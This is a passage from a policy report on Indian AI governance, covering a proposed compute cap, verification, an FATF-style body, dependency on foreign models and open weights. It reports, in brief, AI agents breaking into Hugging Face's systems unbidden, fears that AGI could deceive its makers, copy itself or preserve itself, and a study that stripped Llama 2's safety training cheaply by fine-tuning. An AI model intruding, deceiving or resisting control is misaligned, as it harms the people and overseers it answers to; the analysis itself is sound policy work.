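The cap would therefore not restrict India for many years, which explains much of its appeal. Waslekar calls the agreement an inverse of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons, while the rest gave them up and got access to civilian nuclear power in return. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about a possible AI treaty, describes that exchange as a key part of the deal. Waslekar's plan would set the same limit for everyone, but only a few companies,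 mostly American and Chinese, would ever reach it.

A uniform limit addresses India's old complaint about discrimination, but it would not make countries equal, because a company with better data and methods can get more from the same number of operations. It also needs the consent of the United States and China, which would lose most. Waslekar expected both governments to be more receptive than people thought, since neither wants a few corporations to become too powerful. By September 2026, several heads of American AI laboratories were asking for slower progress, but the Trump administration still opposed a halt.

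The cap is also very high for its purpose. Mythos and the agents that broke into Hugging Face probably took less than 10^28 operations to train, so an agreement signed in 2025 would have stopped neither. Waslekar chose a figure well above what he expected GPT-5 to need and wanted experts to validate it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It campaign for a halt to superintelligence, also describes many of its thresholds as guesses. A cap of 10^25 would restrain the frontier immediately but might also bind Sarvam. A limit that leaves India free to catch up with today's models cannot prevent the dangers those models already pose.

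Gains in efficiency weaken the cap further. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 180 over the five years before the first review. A model trained at the limit at the end of that period could then match one that would have needed 1.8 × 10^30 operations at the start. To hold abilities steady, negotiators would have to lower the cap every year.

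Waslekar proposed a second limit, of 10^21 operations for inference, which means running a finished model. He gave no unit of time, and the meaning depends on it:

- As a lifetime total for one model, a single H100 would use it up in 29 days, so no company could run a popular chatbot.
- As a limit per second for one company, it would allow about 2.5 million H100s.
- As a limit for one answer, a model with 100 billion active parameters could write about five billion tokens (pieces of words) before reaching it.

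Only the limit per second looks useful, because it could restrict very large swarms of agents. It would have to cover a company's whole fleet, or the company could avoid it by spreading the agents across several data centres.

### Could anyone check it?

A very high cap is easier to verify than a low one. To perform 10^28 operations in six months, a company would need about 1.6 million H100s at the same 40 per cent efficiency. The chips, with their servers and cooling, would draw more than two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less power, but inspectors could still find a site that large from satellite images, electricity contracts and chip orders.

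Locating a data centre does not show what its chips are doing, because a company can use the same hardware to train one model and serve another to customers. A company could also spread a training run across several sites, or train a model in stages and count each stage separately. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised what researchers think a halt to AI development would require: tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, building location checks into the hardware, concentrating computing power in a few registered data centres, and inspecting them. To enforce a cap, inspectors would also need reliable records of each training run, including later rounds of training.

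India could not do the tracking itself, because it neither designs nor makes the chips. Under its nuclear agreement with the United States, it separated its civilian reactors from its military ones and opened only the civilian ones to international inspection. It might offer a similar arrangement for data centres. But if every government exempted its military computers, the cap would not cover some of the places where a dangerous system is most likely to appear.

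The sharpest doubts came from within the group that published the idea. At the July 2025 panel, Saran asked how anyone would enforce an international treaty and advised India to develop its own capabilities first, since "the world respects only your capabilities". He noted that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had never come into force. India is part of the reason, because it is one of the 44 countries that must ratify the treaty and it has not signed. Six months later, in his foreword to the study, Saran wrote that it was in India's interest to work towards rules against misuse. The two positions are consistent if India builds first and negotiates afterwards, but a country that does this has less reason to want a cap once it has caught up.

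### The Brahmastra

Chadha (2026), in *Dealing with the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra*, expressed the same fear through a story from the *Mahabharata*. Vivek Chadha is a retired colonel, and MP-IDSA, the defence ministry's institute, published his brief in February, just after the New Delhi summit opened. The Brahmastra is the most powerful weapon in the Indian epics. The teacher Drona passes its secret to his son Ashwatthama, who fires it in anger at an unborn child. Arjuna fires his own in reply, but recalls it when he sees what the two weapons could do. Ashwatthama does not know how to recall his, and only divine intervention undoes the harm.

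Chadha expects AGI to outperform a room full of Nobel laureates, which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence. He thinks it will teach itself, so people will lose control of the direction in which it improves. It might then deceive its makers, copy itself or act to preserve itself. He accepts that such a system could build a better world than selfish humans have, but he thinks even a slight chance that it treats humans as outsiders could be catastrophic.

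The story closely fits one part of this danger, since an AI developer, like Ashwatthama, may be able to start something they cannot stop. The comparison is misleading in other ways. The Brahmastra goes where its user sends it, whereas Chadha fears a system with its own aims. Arjuna can recall the weapon because he has learned how, but there may be nobody who knows how to recall an AGI. The epic suggests finding a worthier owner, which would not solve the problem if no owner could control the system.

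That lesson is also uncomfortable for India. In the epic, those who already know the secret decide who deserves it. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government decided who should get Mythos, and India mostly did not get it.

Chadha wants an international organisation modelled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing and sends teams to evaluate how well countries apply them. The new body would set rules for AI, collect warnings from specialists, and work with regional groups as the FATF does. Chadha thinks India should take the lead because it is the most populous country, stands outside great-power rivalry, and speaks for the Global South.

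The model is attractive in Delhi because the FATF kept Pakistan on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring from 2018 to 2022. Indian officials regard that as one of the few international measures that made Pakistan act against terrorist financing. The FATF did this without a treaty or a police force, because banks treat business with a listed country as riskier, which costs that country money.

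Money moves through thousands of banks in some 200 countries and territories, and the FATF checks whether each government supervises its own banks. By contrast, only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, could build AGI in the near future. A review of how Portugal or Kenya regulates AI would reveal almost nothing about what those companies are training. Inspectors would have to enter the laboratories, and only the US and Chinese governments could make the companies admit them.

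The penalty would also be hard to reproduce. The FATF's lists have force partly because the United States and other financial powers back them, but an AI body would have to list one of the powers whose support it needed. It would have to work much faster too, because countries can wait years between full FATF evaluations, while a frontier model may be out of date within months.

Such a body would be more useful for checking how AI spreads than for controlling the frontier. It could assess whether countries stop chip smuggling, investigate people who use models to plan attacks, and make cloud companies identify large customers. Many governments would have something to inspect in these areas, and a country with weak controls could endanger its neighbours. The body could also check national registers of large data centres, which would help enforce a cap like Waslekar's.

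### Researchers who reject the existential framing

Waslekar and colleagues present the dissenting views of seven Indian researchers and practitioners, most of them at IIT Madras, where Soniya Kute interviewed people for the study. They conclude that AI safety in India is mainly about fairness, access and good administration.

Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, who founded the organisation AI and Tech Ethics, says most directly that existential risk "will never be central to India's discourse" because the country's challenges are practical. The challenges he lists include biased data, misuse of surveillance, opaque government and fragile supply chains. Jai Asundi, who directs a technology policy centre, doubts that AI can benefit everyone when people in villages and cities have such different access to it. Tulasi B. of Christ University worries about deepfakes, fraud and students who stop thinking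 for themselves.

At IIT Madras, Srinivasa Chakravarthy compares AI with nuclear energy, which posed an existential threat when scientists discovered it. "The threat is still there," he says. "But we are still there, too!" He thinks the outcome depends on the culture of the people who use the technology. Mitesh Khapra, who leads the language project AI4Bharat, says that "sometimes we over-worry" and would start by using AI where bias rarely matters. Two colleagues at the institute's Centre for Responsible AI focus on retraining workers and on patients' privacy.

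In the published extracts, only Narayanan and Chakravarthy comment on existential danger. Khapra was answering a question about bias and culture, so his remark does not show what he thinks about a model that can design a pathogen. Seven people are also too few to represent Indian science.

Chakravarthy's argument relies on survival so far, which is weak evidence of safety. Nobody would be left to record the failure after a full-scale nuclear war, and the world came close to one in 1962. Nuclear weapons also do nothing until people use them, so a wise culture can keep them locked away. A wise culture would help less with a system that acts by itself. Narayanan makes a stronger case. India has few specialists and a small safety budget, and money spent on an uncertain future danger cannot be used to repair a welfare system that is excluding people now.

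Waslekar and colleagues call the concern about diverted attention valid, but answer that it ignores long-term threats to national security. They cite warnings from Nobel laureates and argue that policymakers, who included loss of control in the Guidelines, are more forward-thinking than the scientists. The laureates' warnings carry some weight because several of them helped create the technology, but the Guidelines carry much less because MeitY's committee dealt with loss of control so briefly. A better reply is that the two kinds of work need different people. A biosecurity exercise would take a few days from officials and microbiologists, who would not otherwise be auditing welfare software.

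Opinion at IIT Madras may have shifted since then. Ravindran, who heads its Centre for Responsible AI, called for independent inspectors in a September column.

### How likely is AGI?

Indian estimates of the likelihood of AGI vary widely. Srikanth Velamakanni, the head of Fractal, asked the July 2025 panel to suppose a 20 per cent chance of AGI within three years. Later in the discussion he put the chance at 50 to 60 per cent within five years, and compared AGI to an asteroid with a 10 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. Chadha calls AGI inevitable and claims that experts disagree only about the date, but experts in India and elsewhere disagree about more than that.

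*AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), an article in Organiser, a weekly close to the Hindu nationalist movement behind the ruling party, called claims that AGI was imminent "highly misleading". Abhishek Singh, who then ran the IndiaAI Mission, told the Hindustan Times that India was not in the race for AGI (Sharma, *Not in AGI race, sovereignty is our aim*, 2026). Singh's remark is not evidence about how likely AGI is, because a country can stay out of the race and still suffer from its outcome.

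Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. Sharma describes AGI as able to perform any intellectual task a human can, whereas Waslekar's essay uses the term for AI that surpasses human intelligence. Someone could consistently expect AGI by 2030 under Sharma's definition and doubt it under Waslekar's.

Carnegie India has done the most to make scepticism about AGI respectable in Delhi. Its American parent, the Carnegie Endowment (2023), called claims of imminent superintelligence "speculative and technically disputed". A Carnegie India podcast later featured the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a "normal technology" that will change society gradually, as electricity did. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, he objects to predictions of catastrophe because he thinks current systems are not on a path to general intelligence, and even capable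 systems gain power in the world only through the choices of people and institutions.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without anyone choosing to let them in, which counts against Kapoor's second objection. His argument about the economy is stronger, because hospitals and banks can take years to reorganise their work around a new tool.

Rudra Chaudhuri said in December 2025, as director of Carnegie India, that Americans and Chinese often discussed superintelligence while India looked at what AI could do for farmers, patients and students. Lokmat Times' *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025) gives his example of 16 million farmers who receive AI advice on crops in 19 or 20 languages. Nidhi Singh (2026) of Carnegie India argued after the summit that development outcomes were "not secondary concerns to be addressed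 after the questions of safety". Neither argument depends on AGI being unlikely, and Chaudhuri later planned a "Trusted AI Corridor" on the assumption that India needed the strongest models.

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) treats AI mainly as a matter of power between states. Harsh Pant (2026), in *The Great AI Race*, compared AI's role in strategic competition to that of nuclear technology during the Cold War. A volume that ORF published in January 2025 comes closer to catastrophic risk, with a chapter on AI models for assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear disasters. That chapter treats AI as a tool for dealing with them, whereas Waslekar and colleagues fear that AI could cause them.

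The Takshashila Institution's *A Pathway to AI Governance* (Reddy, Pai and colleagues, 2023) examines the stages of the AI supply chain in terms of India's national interest. That approach suits decisions about chips, data and cloud services, but it is less helpful for a danger that crosses borders and does not depend on who owns the supply chain.

A few Indians take AGI seriously and want to build it, and they see the main danger as someone else building it first. In November 2024 the Vivekananda International Foundation (VIF), a Delhi institute whose founding director was Ajit Doval, hosted a talk by a retired air force officer on India's place in the AGI race. According to VIF, the talk covered the investment India would need to become a leader. A panel on an "AGI-enabling ecosystem", which Digital Watch summarised in *Indias Roadmap to an AGI-Enabled Future*, discussed energy, computing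 and research in similar terms.

Hopes and fears about AGI and superintelligence were "not really on display" at the New Delhi summit, according to *The Moving and the Still*, a post in an American visitor's newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The writer did not blame the Indian hosts, and thought that people from all over the world were avoiding the subject.

### What has reached policy

By 6 December 2026 the government had announced none of the main proposals in the form their authors wanted.

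| Proposal | Nearest official step |
|---|---|
| AI security unit in the National Security Council | A planned command centre under MeitY for cyber threats from advanced AI |
| Exercises on bioweapons, cyberattacks and autonomous escalation | CERT-In's cybersecurity exercises |
| National security impact reports for all models | None announced |
| Entry barriers for dangerous models | A possible preference for Indian models in critical sectors |
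| National AI Council under the prime minister | AIGEG, under the IT minister, with one seat for the National Security Council Secretariat |
| Worldwide cap on computing power | None announced |
| International body like the FATF | Vaishnaw's call for shared principles among the leading AI countries |

In most of these cases officials were responding to a different problem. The command centre followed the alarm over Mythos, and one official told Aryan that the government had "to act as one unit" because the threat would soon grow. The preference for Indian models followed the American cutoff in June. In July MeitY's Secretary, Krishnan, said there was "no other option but to build domestic capacity", according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026). Building domestic capacity makes sense for banks worried about losing a supplier, but Indian chips and models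 would not protect anyone from a pathogen designed elsewhere.

The study had influential supporters, but their statements were milder than its recommendations. Founding Fuel's *India's AI Gambit* (2026) reported that Joshi said at the launch that "we must evaluate foundational models", but his board only gives advice. At the same event, Preeti Banzal, from the Principal Scientific Adviser's office, said that "one AI rule cannot work" and that sectoral regulators should adapt, which was already the position in the Guidelines. Saran's remark about unseen work suggests that the National Security Council may have taken up some of the proposals in secret.

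By the autumn, the fear of superintelligence had spread beyond the security institutes. *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), Ajay Kumar's Business Standard column for Gandhi's birthday, treated human extinction within the decade as a serious possibility (ahimsa is Sanskrit for non-violence). Kumar proposed rules that become stricter as a model's abilities grow, like the safety levels for pathogen laboratories. A customer-service system that learned to find and correct a company's mistakes by itself would need new checks, even if its official purpose stayed the same. His proposal is more practical than the study's top tier, because a model that crosses a threshold would face more tests and oversight instead of an automatic ban. He also wanted officials to have delegated authority to act quickly, as aviation regulators do when they discover a fault in an aircraft.

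The exercises would be the easiest proposal to adopt. In July, the junior IT minister told Parliament that CERT-In had run exercises with 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, according to *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026). The National Security Council could hold a similar exercise on an engineered outbreak with the health and home ministries and a few microbiologists, without needing a new law.

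## Colonial dependency and catastrophe compared

Indian officials acted on few of the security institutes' proposals about extreme risk, but the American cutoff of June 2026 changed their plans within weeks. In Delhi, the fear of dependency is much older than the fear of AI escaping human control. People who fear dependency often treat talk of catastrophe as a distraction or a trick, though the two fears justify several of the same policies.

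### The digital colony

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, argued at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026 that foreign companies use the questions Indians put to their models to improve those models, which then attract more Indian users. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He compared this to colonial India, which exported cotton and imported cloth.

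Amit Shukla, a joint secretary in the foreign ministry's Cyber Diplomacy Division, had made the political half of the argument in May, speaking in a personal capacity. In ThePrint's *Indian AI firms staring at a structural trap* (2026), he warns Indian companies renting foreign models that "anybody can feel very upset about you and switch it off". On this view, India provides the data and the customers, pays for the finished product, and can lose access to it without notice.

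The argument combines three claims, about money, coercion and culture, and the evidence for each is different.

The best figures on money are for advertising, an older business than AI. The Navhind Times' *The hidden cost of free tech* (2025) valued India's digital advertising market at 7 to 8.4 billion dollars in 2025, with 70 to 75 per cent going to the American companies Google and Meta. That is 4.9 to 6.3 billion dollars a year, much of it paid by Indian businesses to reach Indian customers, and at least four times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget.

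Comparable figures for AI are harder to find, partly because the companies have been giving their products away. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of one of its paid plans, and Google made a similar offer through Jio. The companies presumably expect to profit later from the data they collect and the habits users form now. The Wire applied the academic term "data colonialism" to Google's planned AI centre in Visakhapatnam, arguing that Indian data would feed models that make money elsewhere.

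The comparison with cotton works only in part. A bale of cotton is gone once it has been shipped, but Sarvam can still train on a Hindi web page after OpenAI has copied it. Chat logs are different because only the company that runs the chatbot has them, so Raghavan's argument is much stronger for chat logs than for public text.

India also exports skilled work. Ashok Chandak, who leads two semiconductor industry associations, pointed out at the same event as Shukla that Indian engineers staff the design centres of Nvidia, AMD and Intel, which own what the engineers invent. AI could replace some of the work India sells. The Next Web reported that in June 2026 the American property company Opendoor closed its Indian office, affecting about 250 employees, and that its chief executive cited AI-native teams. That is a tiny share of an industry that employs more than five million people, but it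 shows how India could lose wages to technology it is paying for.

The June cutoff is the clearest evidence about coercion. The day before, Tata Consultancy Services announced that it would give 50,000 employees access to Anthropic's Claude. In an earlier case, in July 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European Union sanctions on the refiner. Nayara had broken no Indian law. It went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

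Neither case was strictly coercion, because nobody demanded anything from India in return. The June order also cut off American customers at first. But Indian negotiators have to account for the power to withdraw access even when nobody is using it against them. Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of AI&Beyond, told Gupta that case-by-case approvals could turn access into "a bilateral bargaining tool".

The cultural claim is partly about language. Raghavan said that most AI is built for English first, while almost 57 per cent of people prefer to use it in their own language. Using AI in other languages can cost more, because companies often charge by the token. In an example OpenAI published in 2024, a short passage took 27 tokens in English and 145 in Gujarati, 5.4 times as many. The company's new method of splitting text reduced the counts to 24 and 33, a ratio of 1.4. Foreign companies can evidently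 fix such problems when they want Indian customers.

Political slant is harder to fix. Nitin Desai, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, asked a Chinese model about the 1989 events at Tiananmen, and it refused to answer. In *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (Business Standard, 2026), he also describes a test in which a Chinese model gave balanced answers in English and pro-Chinese ones in Chinese. Answers from several American, French and Chinese models seemed to reflect the outlook of their home governments.

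An Indian model could have the same problem. In early 2024, Google Gemini's answer to a question about whether Modi was a fascist enraged Indian officials, according to Deccan Herald. A developer that gets its chips from the Indian government would have good reason to keep its model from giving such an answer. Desai therefore wants domestic models that are relatively free of government control.

Feminism in India's *Algorithmic Colonialism, Made In India* argues that India is reproducing the same extractive logic at home. When welfare software wrongly removes a widow from the pension list, she is no better off if an Indian company wrote it. This criticism shows a limit to what Indian ownership can achieve, but it does not refute the dependency argument, which is about power between countries.

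### A history of refusals

Raghavan dated the trade in cotton and cloth to a hundred years ago, which is slightly too late. By the 1920s, Indian mills made more cloth than the country imported, though mostly on machines from Lancashire. Sarvam similarly relies on American chips.

Indians who compare AI to colonialism do not necessarily fear a milder outcome than people who warn of catastrophe. Colonial rule distorted trade, but dependency was also a catastrophe in itself. About three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, while the government in London decided how much shipping to spare for grain.

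After independence, nuclear policy was the main grievance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised a country as a nuclear power only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China had done so in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. The treaty would have required India to permanently give up a weapon that China could keep, and India refused to sign. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, who became foreign minister that year, called the system "nuclear apartheid".

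India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten export controls. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for the power station at Tarapur, near Mumbai, but a 1978 American law restricted nuclear exports to any country that kept some of its nuclear sites closed to inspectors. France took over the supply in 1982. Indian officials learned from this that a new American law could override an existing contract.

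In the 1980s India wanted a Cray supercomputer, partly to forecast the monsoon. The US government feared that India would use it to design weapons, so it refused to sell the model India wanted and offered a weaker one. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, which unveiled the PARAM 8000 three years later. The machine linked many modest processors instead of relying on a few very fast ones. India got round the refusal through this clever design and a British supplier willing to provide the processors, though Indians often tell the story as one of self-reliance.

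India took much longer to develop its own cryogenic rocket engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel. In the early 1990s the United States pressed Russia not to give India the technology because it might help India build missiles. Such engines are poorly suited to missiles because crews have to load the fuel shortly before launch. India did not fly its own successfully until January 2014. A two-decade delay was bearable for satellites, but it would be far more serious for AI, where models go out of date within months.

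### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

With this history in mind, many Indians suspect that AI safety rules are another way to keep them behind. The Goan's *India AI Impact Summit and rise of development-first AI* (2026) says the early safety summits centred on voluntary commitments by a few companies, most of them in San Francisco. *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, from MeitY's e-governance division, NeGD, describes a session at the New Delhi summit on how developing countries could stop being "rule-takers".

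The June order is the best recent evidence for the suspicion. Anthropic reviewed the technique it believed had alarmed officials and found that it exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. A ban based on nationality was also poorly suited to the danger, since a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards works equally well for an American. When the government relaxed the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

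National advantage explains the order better than corporate advantage does, because the order did not protect the leading companies. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it forced Anthropic to withdraw its best products and that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The Next Web reported that Amazon's chief executive had set off the crackdown by warning the Treasury secretary about Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so this would have been an odd way to protect its position.

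Other cases count more directly against the suspicion. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a Californian safety bill, which the governor then vetoed. If such rules mainly kept out competitors, the companies should have welcomed them. The law California passed in 2025 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, so those duties would not apply to Sarvam. The American government does not want worldwide rules either. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* reports that Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation at the New Delhi summit, urged other countries to pursue "a sovereign AI capability". American companies would want to sell those countries the chips they need for this.

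India has also suffered from controls that were too weak. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought parts for its bomb programme from European companies. Stricter export controls would have favoured the existing nuclear powers but would also have made India safer.

Indian officials know from their own practice that a rule can serve two purposes. The March 2024 advisory came soon after Gemini's answer about Modi and briefly required permission to release untested models. Deccan Herald commented that if such pressure on foreign platforms also helped domestic rivals, "nobody in New Delhi would complain".

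A fair way to judge a safety rule is to ask whether it would reduce the danger if India led in AI. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen would, whereas banning foreign users mostly would not. The motives of the people proposing the rule matter less. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, argue that the heads of the AI companies may be trying to fool the public, and that AI may kill everyone even if they are.

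### Human and national sovereignty

According to Waslekar and colleagues, American and Chinese investors fear for human sovereignty, while Indian policymakers fear for national sovereignty, because the two groups compare AI with different things. The investors think of the industrial revolution and want scientific discoveries, while the policymakers think of India's digital revolution and want development.

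The study also connects dependency with catastrophe. Five months before the June cutoff, it warned that India could lose access to critical AI in a crisis if a few foreign companies or states controlled the most powerful models. Desai also addresses both fears. His first priority is a global agreement to keep AI under control, and dependency comes later in his list.

Human control of AI is necessary for Indian sovereignty but not enough to guarantee it. If people lost control of the AI systems that ran India's economy and army, the Indian government would lose its sovereignty even if an Indian company had built those systems. India could also lose its sovereignty while people kept full control of AI, if all of those people worked in Washington or Beijing.

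The dangers also differ in certainty and permanence. Dependency already exists, while the chance of an AI catastrophe is disputed. According to Samrat X and Sharma, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton considers a 10 per cent chance of human extinction a reasonable estimate, but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible one. India recovered from colonial rule, after terrible suffering, because Indians were still there to organise against it. Recovery would be impossible after extinction and might be impossible after a permanent loss of control. A fairly small chance of such an outcome can therefore matter more than the near certainty of dependency. That doesn't necessarily mean India should spend more on preventing catastrophe, because it can reduce its dependency by its own efforts but has little influence over American laboratories.

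### What Indians think

No published poll seems to have asked Indians to weigh foreign control of AI against AI that nobody controls. The closest surveys cover general attitudes toward AI.

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the polling company Ipsos asked 19,504 adults in 28 countries whether AI products and services "have more benefits than drawbacks". In India 71 per cent agreed, compared with 35 per cent in the United States. Ipsos interviewed only about 500 Indians, all online, and warned that its Indian sample was more urban, educated and affluent than the population.

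In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In India 89 per cent did, the highest share of any country surveyed. But only 14 per cent of Indians had heard or read a lot about AI, so much of that trust probably reflects their general view of the government. Neither question mentioned bioweapons, extinction or dependency.

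Evidence about experts is even more limited. In a 2024 paper on AI regulation, Mohanty and Sahu drew on seventeen anonymous interviews with senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars. Such interviews can reveal what people say in private, but seventeen are too few to show how many officials hold each view.

### Six policies

The table compares what each fear would recommend on its own.

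| Policy | Fear of dependency | Fear of catastrophe | Same advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing imported models | For: tests can find back doors and political bias | For: tests can find dangerous abilities | Yes, with different tests |
| Open-weight models | For: no foreign government can switch them off | Against, for the strongest models: nobody can recall them | No, above some level of ability |
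| A national frontier model | For: it replaces a foreign supplier | Wary: it adds a competitor and another model to steal | Only with strict testing and security |
| A cap on computing power | For, if it restrains the leaders and leaves India room to grow | For, at a level low enough to prevent new dangers | On having a cap, but not on its level |
| A pause | For, if only the leaders stop; against, if everyone does | For, if outsiders can verify it | Partly |
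| Incident reporting | For: India stops relying on foreign companies' goodwill | For: near misses give early warning | Yes |

Testing is the easiest place to combine concerns about dependency and catastrophe. An examiner worried about dependency might check whether a model sends data abroad, or whether its answer about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state that China claims, changes when the question is in Chinese. An examiner worried about catastrophe would ask the model about pathogens. Both need access to the model, secure computers and skilled staff, which account for most of the cost. Waslekar and colleagues add that domestic safety research would give India bargaining power. The main risk is that officials would use the tests to shut out competitors of Sarvam, an Indian AI developer. Applying the same tests to Indian models would make that harder.

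A legal duty to report incidents would also serve both aims. It would make India less dependent on developers' honesty, which was all CERT-In could rely on in October 2026, and the reports could reveal a dangerous pattern early.

A cap or a pause causes more trouble because its effect depends on who has to stop. India could close part of the gap if the leaders stopped for a year while it continued, but the gap would stay the same if everyone stopped. People who fear catastrophe could accept an exemption for countries that are far behind, since they are not creating the newest dangers. The disagreement would start once India caught up and wanted to keep its exemption.

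A national frontier model raises the problem sooner. Business Standard reported that Sarvam plans a trillion-parameter model for coding, cybersecurity, biomolecules and advanced manufacturing. People who fear catastrophe would want to test such a model's skill in cybersecurity and biology.

Such a model need not take much computing power. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

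C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time, and its developer trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the 10^26 mark for frontier training. Sarvam's 4,096 subsidised H100s could do this in about three weeks, at 40 per cent of their peak speed. A safety rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would miss such a model entirely, so India would have to test what the model could do.

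India may not need a frontier model. Outlook Business reports that Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran of the Tata group see more value in applications. Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, thinks India does not need to win the model race as long as it "cannot be switched off". If a good but older model is enough for hospitals, banks and ministries, India can reduce its dependency without joining the race. This approach works less well for cyber defence, where the attacker may have the newest model.

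### Open-weight models

The sharpest conflict is over open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and change the model.

An Indian bank that downloads such a model can adapt it to Marathi, run it on its own computers and keep its customers' data there. No foreign government can switch off the bank's copy. After the June cutoff, Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, urged Indians to use smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. Bindra told Gupta that models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen could also be much cheaper to run, although the US government might see their widespread use in India as a political signal.

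This independence may not last. Amit Shukla expects the development of open models to level off soon, because companies that spend billions of dollars on a model will want to charge for it. The bank's copy would keep working, but it would fall further behind each year.

Open weights protect the bank, but they also make a dangerous model impossible to withdraw. A company that keeps the weights to itself can withdraw a model within hours, as Anthropic did in June. That withdrawal was bad for India, but a company should be able to react the same way if users discover that its model can guide them through making a pathogen. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have deleted its own copy and asked websites to do the same, but thousands of other copies would have kept running.

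Built-in safeguards do not solve this. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's open Llama 2 models, including the largest, with less than $200 and a single GPU. They trained the models a little further on examples of harmful requests that received helpful answers. A company that runs its own model can at least watch for misuse. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get past the safeguards, but this also leaves Indian users' data with an American company during that time.

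Supporters of open models reply that Indian restraint would achieve little because Chinese companies will publish their models regardless. This is largely right for models no stronger than those already public. The argument is weaker for the first model to reach a new level of danger, because a single decision not to publish it could delay public access to such a model by months.

The case for openness also depends on the kind of danger. If a public model is good at finding software flaws, defenders can use it to find and fix them, although attackers would benefit more in India because patching there is slow. A new pathogen has no quick fix. India therefore has a good reason to accept more openness about hacking capabilities than about biological ones, and developers can act on that difference. In a 2025 experiment, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training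 data, and the model resisted extensive later training on the material. It could still use such information when given it in a prompt, so filtering reduces the danger without removing it.

Much of the conflict disappears because India can escape dependency by having a copy that no foreign government can switch off, without everyone else having one. Sarvam can already provide this for its own models through Token Factory, a service it opened in November 2026 to run its own and foreign models for customers on GPUs in India. Sarvam could offer its trillion-parameter model there first, let independent experts test it for several months, and publish the weights only if they found nothing seriously dangerous. Until then, Indian customers would have a model that the US government could not directly control, and Sarvam could still withdraw it if something went wrong.

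This would not give India the strongest models, which are American. To get those, India would need a developer such as Anthropic to place a copy under Indian control, and after June 2026 the developer would probably need the US government's permission.

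## What cooperation on safety could look like

India can buy chips and train models on its own, but it needs foreign partners to examine a closed American model before release, or to learn that a foreign AI agent has entered an Indian network. It already has agreements on AI with most of the governments that could help, but those agreements deal mainly with trade, chips and skills.

### What the existing agreements contain

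The agreements with the United States are mostly about infrastructure. In February 2025 Modi and Donald Trump launched the TRUST initiative on strategic technology. Its main AI item was a plan for large American-origin data centres in India. On 15 November 2026 India signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries, as part of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure technology supply chains. Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026) described the declaration's purpose as cooperation on infrastructure, supply chains and technology security. The governments promised working groups and proposed five subjects for them, including "AI security and resilience", according to Prokerala's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). A group on that subject could take on safety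 work, but in November it was still only a proposal.

Britain's AI dealings with India are largely commercial. The latest announcement, the Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026), is dated 3 December and covers four British developers who will pilot their tools in Indian companies. The European Union has gone a little further. In February 2025 its AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission agreed to work together on large language models and tools for responsible AI, though they announced no staff or budget for the work.

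In July 2026 India and Japan agreed to develop an AI ecosystem described by eight adjectives, the first of which is "safe". The most concrete promise in ANI's *India, Japan Deepen AI Cooperation for Safe, Human-Centric Ecosystem* (2026) is Japan's goal of inviting 500 Indian AI professionals by 2030.

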